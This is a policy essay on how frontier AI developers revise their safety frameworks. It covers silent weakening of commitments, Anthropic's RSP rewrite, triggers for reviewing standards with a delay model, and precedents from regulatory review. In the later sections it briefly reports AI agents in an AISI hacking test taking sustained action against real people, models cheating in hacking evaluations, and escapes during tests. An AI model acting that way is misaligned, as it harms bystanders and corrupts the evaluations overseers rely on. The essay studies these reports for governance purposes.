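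A bigger weakness is that no human besides Zhu coded the data. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made the first pass, and Zhu then settled the doubtful cases. As a check, two Claude models independently coded a sample, and they agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material. On whether the developer had announced the changes, the agreement score was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were between announced and partly announced, and the overall rates on the sample moved by only a few points. Still, the same person designed the categories and held the hypothesis, and models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. Having independent people code a few hundred entries would resolve much of this uncertainty.

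There is no comparison group either, so nobody knows whether 64% is high for a safety standard. Nobody has applied the same measure to the electrical code, but it would probably do far better, because the NFPA publishes its drafts and the panels must explain their rejections in writing.

### Which way the changes go

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Leaving out any one developer keeps the share between 67% and 78%. Some of Zhu's rules raise this share, such as counting a change that made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another as a weakening. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

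The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, which have no earlier version to compare with. If they are included, weakenings and removals make up 48% of all material changes. Meta's second version, for example, added 57 commitments, more than twice as many as it changed. But when developers edit a specific commitment they have already made, they usually loosen it.

Counting changes doesn't measure how much each one matters for safety. Removing "e.g. 2x" from a threshold counts the same as removing a promise to stop training. One new commitment to outside review could matter more than ten lost details about method, or much less if the company words it loosely.

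Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, which counts a change as silent unless the developer said what had changed, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the developer didn't mention the subject at all, the figures were close, at 33% and 30%. So when developers weakened a rule, they were more likely to mention the subject without saying how the rule had changed. Microsoft's remark about "adjusting" its schedule is a typical example.

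In seven of the eight revisions, a larger share of weakenings than strengthenings went unidentified. If both were equally likely to go unidentified, this would happen in at least seven of eight revisions only about 4% of the time. Some of the comparisons rest on few changes, though. OpenAI's revision, for example, had only two strengthenings.

Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit some changes. The people who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and miss the individual commitments that changed within each theme. That would explain many of the omissions, but not why weakenings are omitted more often. Alternatively, organisations may describe what they add more readily than what they give up, perhaps without meaning to conceal anything. The second explanation fits the data better, although Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

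Stelling and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without clear justification, and warned that without changelogs outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. The scores involve judgement, and they measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a framework it replaced two months after the study appeared in December 2025.

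### Testing the developers' defence

Developers reply that many early commitments were worth dropping. They wrote the first frameworks before anyone had run one, and some of the details turned out to be impractical or soon became obsolete.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety policy required tests every three months. Anthropic admitted that, in the first year, it had finished one round three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and that it couldn't reliably measure the safety margin the policy required. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. The three-day delay would be a poor reason to double the interval, but the fixed margin wasn't protecting anyone if no one knew how to measure it. Anthropic disclosed both changes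 in its changelog.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted its unilateral commitments to be "difficult but still achievable in the current environment".

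Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because of competition, not technical feasibility. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Suppose three developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one of them stops, the total falls from three points to two. Stopping makes things worse only if it raises the risk from each of the other two by more than half. That could happen if, for instance, the careful company's research was keeping its rivals' models safe, but it is a large effect, and Anthropic doesn't estimate it in the policy. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected this situation to arise, and concedes that it "has not yet arisen".

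Anthropic has kept part of the promise, with conditions. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI and Google are close behind, so these conditions will seldom be met. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. This would help if the whole industry became careful, but it does nothing about a single reckless competitor.

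*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Before that rewrite, in April 2025, OpenAI's framework began allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind began allowing comparisons with competitors to inform its release decisions. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Each company can point to its laxest competitor, which could then set the standard for all of them.

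Other changes in version 3.0 are hard to defend on either ground. Anthropic dropped its list of worrying capabilities that don't yet have thresholds, though keeping one takes little work and gives rivals no advantage. The industry badly lacks this kind of work. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers score close to zero on finding unknown risks. Anthropic's new risk reports must explain how it chooses which threats to assess, which partly replaces the list. The old policy also promised plans for security audits, which were expected to include independent checks and tests by recognised experts. A shorter and vaguer passage in the Frontier Compliance Framework now covers audits, and Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that connected the two.

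It seems harsh to call some other changes weakenings. Version 3.0 replaced the fourfold and six-month triggers for a full assessment with a risk report every three to six months. This removed the trigger for a sudden jump in computing power, but the current policy also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

The risk reports are the best argument for the rewrite. The August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 outside contractors, who exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. The Next Web reports that a review found no clearly concerning misuse, and that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The lapse began in the month version 2.2 took effect, so stricter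 wording had not ensured stricter practice. thezvi, who had doubted the value of such reports, wrote that they had proved him wrong.

Even so, Anthropic decides what the reports reveal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review, but had not done so when the August report appeared. The defence is convincing for the early testing rules and partly convincing for the promise to pause. It doesn't explain why smaller commitments disappeared without a mention. Nor is it a reason to leave them unlisted, since a company with good reasons to drop a promise can state both the promise and the reasons.

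### A duty to list every material change

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty that would require developers to list each material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that anyone can check against the text. SB 53 calls for a justification, and the EU Code calls for a changelog of how and why the framework changed. A developer could satisfy either by writing that it has made its safeguard requirements more flexible, without identifying the safeguards. There is no sign so far that SB 53 has helped. The strict silent rate was 60% in the three revisions before it took effect and 67% in the five after, though eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused.

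An entry in such a list can be very short. Microsoft could have written, "Discussion of improvements: was every six months, now at least every twelve. Weaker. Changed to match legal requirements." At that length, even Anthropic's 86 changes in version 3.0 would have filled only a few pages, far less than the account it published. The company's drafters have to agree on each change anyway, so they should already know most of them.

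A developer could still leave out changes that it considers immaterial, or describe a weakening as a clarification. Defining "material" in the law would reduce the first problem, and Zhu's six tests are a reasonable start. Publishing a redline next to the list would help with both, because anyone could look for marked passages that have no entry. Neither the list nor the redline is enough alone. Version 3.1's redline marked fifteen places, six of them editorial, and Anthropic did not state anywhere whether two of the five material changes tightened or loosened the rules.

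Outsiders also need the old text to check a company's account of its changes. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so outsiders cannot check the entries. This matters because the framework, which Anthropic wrote for regulators, follows the company's main policy, which it describes as voluntary. Anthropic revised the AI research threshold in the main policy on 8 July 2026 and made the change in the framework 16 days later.

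A justification due 30 days after a change can arrive after the text has changed again. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, for example, each came 27 days after the previous version. Anthropic's own rule, which requires the new text and changelog by the day a revision takes effect, is better. When a revision weakens a commitment, earlier notice would be better still, because employees, regulators and outside researchers could object while the old commitment still applied.

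The EU's AI Office could start checking for unlisted changes without any new law. It receives every update from the developers that have signed the Code, so it can compare versions and ask about changes missing from the changelog. A requirement to list every change would not stop developers from weakening their frameworks, and it might encourage some to write vaguer commitments that they never need to revise. Stelling and colleagues already find a good deal of vague language, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even about decisions as serious as pausing development. The requirement would therefore be most useful for commitments that are already specific, and regulators would still have to require specific commitments.

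## Which trigger responds in time, and how triggers can be combined

A developer that lists every change to its safety framework can still make the changes too late. On a fixed cycle, it waits until the next scheduled revision to apply what it has learned. An incident trigger works only if someone reports the incident, and a capability trigger works only if a test detects the capability. People who prefer different triggers mostly disagree about which of these failures is most likely and which would do the most harm.

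| Mechanism | Speed | What it misses | False alarms | Cost | Who controls reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | Half the interval, on average, before drafting starts | Nothing for good, but a lesson may wait a full interval | Reviews that find nothing to change | Steady and predictable | Nobody, because the date is fixed |
| As rarely as possible | Slowest | Hazards that fit no exception | Few | Low for firms, high for people exposed to a hazard outside the text | The legislature, and officials who can invoke an exception |
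| After incidents | Fast once someone reports, but after the event | Unreported incidents, and disasters without smaller warnings | Freak accidents, and accidents where someone broke a sound rule | Low until an accident | Whoever reports and investigates |
| At a capability threshold | Can come before any harm | Abilities that nobody tests for, or that tests fail to bring out | Scores that rise without adding danger | Continual testing | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer |
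| Stable duties, replaceable detail | The duty applies at once, but new detail took 36 to 40 months for two device standards | Hazards within the duty that nobody knows how to test | Few | A regulator with its own experts | The regulator and the standards committee |

The speeds assume that the people in the last column act promptly, which OpenAI's staff did not do after their first warning in May 2026.

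The main argument against reopening a standard often is the burden it creates. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) cites the law professor Aaron Nielson, who argues that some "ossification" of rules is useful because people can't plan around rules that keep changing. This counts more against frequent revision than against frequent review, since a review that confirms the text changes nobody's obligations. But reviews still take staff time, and firms may put off investments until they know whether a rule will survive.

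### Adding a backstop to an event trigger

The earlier delay model extends easily to a standard that has both a backstop and an event trigger, such as an incident or a crossed threshold. If the trigger misses a lesson with probability p, and T is the interval between scheduled reviews, the average delay is

(1 − p) × (detection + fast drafting) + p × (T/2 + normal drafting).

The formula leaves out the adoption lag, which would add the same amount under either route.

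Suppose a standard has a 12-month backstop and normal drafting takes 3 months. An event trigger detects an event in 1 month, faster drafting takes 1.5 months, and the trigger misses 40% of lessons. With both triggers, the average delay is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.1 months, compared with 9 months for the calendar alone. With the event trigger alone, 60% of lessons would take 2.5 months and the rest would never lead to a revision.

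| Share of lessons the trigger misses | Average delay, 12-month backstop | Average delay, 36-month backstop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| 80% | 7.7 | 17.3 |
| All | 9.0 | 21.0 |

Response time rises by about 20 days with the shorter backstop, and about eight weeks with the longer one, for each additional ten percentage points of lessons the event trigger misses. If the trigger misses 40% of lessons, combining it with a three-year backstop gives a slower response than an annual review alone.

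Halving the 12-month backstop would cut the average delay from 5.1 months to 3.9, and halving the share of missed lessons would cut it to 3.8. Adding a second trigger might cut it further. If an incident trigger and a capability trigger each miss 40% of lessons independently, together they miss only 16%, and the average delay falls to about 3.5 months. The misses will probably overlap more than that, because a company that underestimates a model may leave it unmonitored, as OpenAI did, and also fail to test it for abilities nobody expects.

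The times vary widely around the average. In the example, six lessons in ten take 2.5 months and the others take from 3 to 15. The slow ones may well be the most important, because unfamiliar dangers are the easiest to miss.

The model also assumes that reviewers find every lesson the trigger missed at the next scheduled review. If they find only two-thirds of the missed lessons at each review, those lessons take 15 months on average and the combined figure rises to 7.5 months. The model does not account for the possibility that fast drafting produces worse rules.

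False alarms are also missing, and they could use up the time that the fast procedure saves. Suppose the trigger fires ten times a year and only two of the alarms call for a new rule. A committee that spent 1.5 months drafting after each alarm would need 15 months of work a year. If it first spent a week checking each alarm and drafted only for the two real ones, it would need a little over five months. An alarm should therefore start a short review, and the committee should begin drafting only if the review finds that a new rule is needed.

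### Choosing the interval

The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), an essay by two Duke University professors, counts at least 20 US statutes that require reviews at fixed intervals, such as every five or ten years. The statutes typically don't give a reason for the interval. The essay argues that reviews should be more frequent where circumstances change faster and less frequent where reviews cost more.

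A small calculation shows how strong these effects might be. Suppose one new lesson arrives each month, each month that a lesson waits costs the public $25,000, and each review costs $1.8 million. Reviews every T months cost $1.8 million/T a month, and waiting costs $25,000 × T/2 a month. The total is lowest at T = 12. If lessons arrive four times as often, the best interval falls to six months. If an event trigger catches 60% of lessons, fewer are left waiting for a scheduled review, and the best interval lengthens from 12 months to about 19.

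Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for frontier AI. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), a recommendation from the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, offers a practical alternative: set only the first review date, and choose the next one at each review. It lists fast technical change and uncertain initial estimates as reasons for a shorter interval, and heavy administrative burdens and investments made in reliance on the rule as reasons for a longer one. Both reasons for a shorter interval apply strongly to frontier AI. The interval still needs an upper limit, because a reviewer who wants to avoid the subject could otherwise choose a distant date.

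### Planned reviews and whether they happened

Researchers call a policy designed to be revised "planned adaptive regulation". In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) apply the term only if the government commits in advance to re-evaluate the policy from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-evaluation.

The researchers examined 32 US federal initiatives for reconsidering old rules, and only five qualified. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Other agencies studied their rules without changing them. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to an adjustment. Some agencies changed or dropped rules without collecting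 evidence on how the rules had worked. Five in 32 is a poor success rate, though the survey was informal and some of the unconfirmed reviews may have happened.

The best-developed of the five programmes covers air quality. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for six common air pollutants every five years. The agency has often been late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. But it completed reviews for all six, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The reviews also narrowed the standard for airborne particles from all suspended matter to particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later to those smaller than 2.5, because studies had tied the smaller particles most closely to disease.

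Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on particles to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues point out that few people will fund research on a question that a regulator has closed for good. A known review date gives funders a reason to support research that could inform the decision. It could do the same for research on measuring AI capabilities, where better tests are badly needed.

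Clear, enforceable duties to review seem to work best. In interviews at several agencies, the Duke researchers found that staff were more likely to carry out reviews when a statute required them "every X years" rather than "periodically". McCray and colleagues add that agencies rarely adopt planned adaptation on their own, and that outsiders such as Congress had imposed the examples they found. Funding also matters. A scientific panel used to review human nutrition standards about every five years, but the reviews became irregular after it lost its core funding in 1995.

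This record is a reason to doubt voluntary promises of regular review from AI developers or regulators. The air quality reviews continued despite years of delay because the law set a deadline and outsiders could sue to enforce it.

### Temporary rules and late reviews

Drafters write emergency rules quickly, with little evidence and often with one accident in mind. An emergency rule should therefore expire unless it is confirmed through the full procedure, as with the electrical code's interim amendments. Drafters can also use that procedure to widen a rule that fits the last accident too closely.

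An interim rule should last longer than the normal drafting process. If drafting takes three months, a six-month rule leaves room for delay, while a three-month rule will lapse if one meeting is missed. Temporary exemptions should also expire, with a limit on renewals. Otherwise they can grow, as the electrical code's exemption for air conditioners did.

Drafters also have to decide what happens if a scheduled review is late.

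| Default if the review is late | Who gains from delay | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The old text stays | Anyone content with the old text | An outdated rule survives indefinitely |
| The text lapses | Anyone who would prefer no rule | A missed deadline removes a protection |
| The requirements tighten | Anyone who wants stricter rules | Developers pay for a regulator's delay |

The US Department of Health and Human Services tried to introduce the second default. A 1980 law already required agencies to plan periodic reviews of rules that heavily affect small businesses. HHS's *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely*, a regulation finalised in January 2021, would have enforced that duty by making many of the department's rules expire if it didn't assess them in time. The next administration withdrew it in 2022, before it took effect. James Broughel of the Mercatus Center,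 a free-market research centre, had estimated that the regulation's benefits would far outweigh its costs, though he accepted that some classes of rule could be exempt.

A sunset clause gives an agency a strong reason to carry out its reviews. But if a safety standard expires because the agency lacked the staff to review it, the penalty falls unfairly on the public, which loses a protection that nobody has judged unnecessary. A firm that dislikes the standard also gains by slowing the review down.

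For frontier AI, an overdue review could suspend the developer's permission to release a substantially more capable model, rather than cause the rule to lapse. The existing rule would stay in force for models already in use. OpenAI's halt clause for Critical models has a similar logic. If the regulator caused the delay, the developer should be able to proceed by satisfying an outside assessor, since otherwise an official could stop a company by doing nothing.

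### Tightening, loosening and who decides

Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced in developers' existing commitments weakened or removed those commitments, which is a good reason to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. A developer could tighten a rule the day it decides to, but before loosening one it would have to publish the new wording with evidence and wait for objections. The slower procedure should also apply when a change is stricter in one respect and looser in another, or developers will bundle looser rules with stricter ones to avoid it.

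There is a risk that every scare will lead to a new rule that nobody can remove, which would make developers hesitate to adopt strict rules at all. Expiry dates on emergency rules reduce this risk, because a hasty, mistaken rule lapses without the developer having to argue for its removal. Regulators must also be willing to relax rules when the evidence supports it, as happened in the air quality reviews.

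Reopening standards frequently may favour the side with more money. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups fear having to fight regulated firms over the same rules again and again. An AI company can send lawyers and engineers to a review every six months, while a small charity may manage one a year. Public funding for outside experts would help, as would a rule that no one can resubmit a rejected proposal to loosen a commitment unless they have new evidence.

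In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rules. The best-known example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every US civil aviation accident, while a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies aircraft. The board was originally part of the Department of Transportation. After cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight in 1974, critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations on the doors, and Congress made the board independent in 1975. FAA staff can help with investigations, but the board excludes them when it decides the probable cause.

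The NTSB studies near misses as well as accidents and recommends changes, but it can't rewrite rules itself. By the time of the 2010 survey, it had made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80% of them. A similar body for AI could decide that an incident or test result requires a review, and leave a regulator or standards committee to write the new text. Others should also be able to request a review. Under a 1946 law, anyone affected by a US federal rule can petition the agency to change it, and the agency must explain a refusal.

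The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the expertise for such a role but lacks the legal powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. An evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting companies it depends on.

### How far the older codes are a guide

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared standards among frontier developers to building codes and fire standards. The comparison is more useful for designing the institutions that revise standards than for deciding how often to revise them. A three-year revision cycle suits wiring rules because wiring changes slowly, but a committee member with a product to sell has much the same conflict of interest in any industry.

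Frontier AI may have a much shorter adoption lag than the electrical code. The code reaches builders through dozens of states and many more local inspectors, whereas a frontier standard might bind only a few companies. An organisation can change its own practices quickly, as AISI did after AI agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people. It reported the incident in August 2026, paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its work. This timescale is close to the 2.5 months in the invented example, although AISI was changing only its own rules.

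A short lag helps only with companies the standard covers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models, and notes that several Chinese laboratories now work near the frontier. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. The average delay under the combined rule was 5.1 months, about as long as that gap. By the time a revised standard binds the leading companies, models with the same abilities may be available from developers it doesn't cover.

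A developer can add a safeguard to a model on its own servers within days, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. For open-weight models, a review after release therefore comes too late to protect anyone from those copies.

Measurements of AI are much less reliable than those in the older fields. Engineers chose the trip current of the ground-fault interrupter from measurements of the human body, which doesn't change between editions of a standard. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its hacking evaluations. It has also found that giving models more computing power during a test changes their measured ability and even how fast frontier models appear to be improving. A standard with a capability threshold should therefore specify the amount of computing power and the tools for the test, which will also have to be revised.

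Incident data on frontier AI are scarce too. Electrocutions numbered in the hundreds each year, so researchers could look for trends despite poor records. If a developer runs 30 high-risk tests without a serious escape, the true rate of serious escapes could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, and the next model may behave differently anyway. A committee for frontier AI can't wait for the kind of statistics that electrical safety panels have, so it must give more weight to near misses and laboratory results, and expect to be wrong more often. This strengthens the case for rules that are easy to correct.

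### Proposals for standards in stages

AISI plans to establish good practice before anyone writes formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, says that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during a model's development. The institute is not seeking to impose requirements, but wants to work with developers on better practices, which "could later inform formal technical standards". An international network of public AI institutes has started similar work on testing and completed its first guidance in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

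This order avoids the EU's mistake of setting a date for legal duties before the standards existed. Guidance is also easier to correct than a formal standard. But developers can ignore it, and the companies most in need of better practice may be the least interested. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop a deployment. The committee wants laws to fill these gaps and says regulation must become more flexible. Good practice could become binding in stages, starting with the practices that several developers already follow.

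OpenAI wants binding rules sooner. Its October blueprint argues that policy should develop "openly and repeatedly", with agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities grow. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules in the United States, based on capabilities and limited to a few well-resourced laboratories. Lehane also supports state laws in the meantime and says that making them consistent "does not mean freezing requirements in place". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes linked national and international standards, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents.

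OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped to found. The foundation will write detailed assessment criteria, based on international standards, that outsiders can check. If the criteria come in separate modules, as planned, a committee could replace one outdated test without revising the others.

Lehane's plan has a capability trigger and an incident trigger but no deadline for review, so it depends on the two signals that are currently measured worst in frontier AI. OpenAI had both signals in the summer of 2026 but hadn't published its promised rewrite by early December, which suggests that a deadline is needed. The call to repeatedly strengthen rules also leaves open how to remove a rule that proves useless and who may weaken one.

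Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that legislatures grant powers before they are needed. A government could first demand information, tests or stronger safeguards, then restrict a developer's access to computing power if necessary. Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and legal protection for companies that share near misses. In the delay model, powers granted in advance would shorten fast drafting, while better tests and shared near misses would reduce the share of lessons that the triggers miss. Such broad powers need limits, such as published reasons, a right of appeal and an expiry date for each emergency measure.
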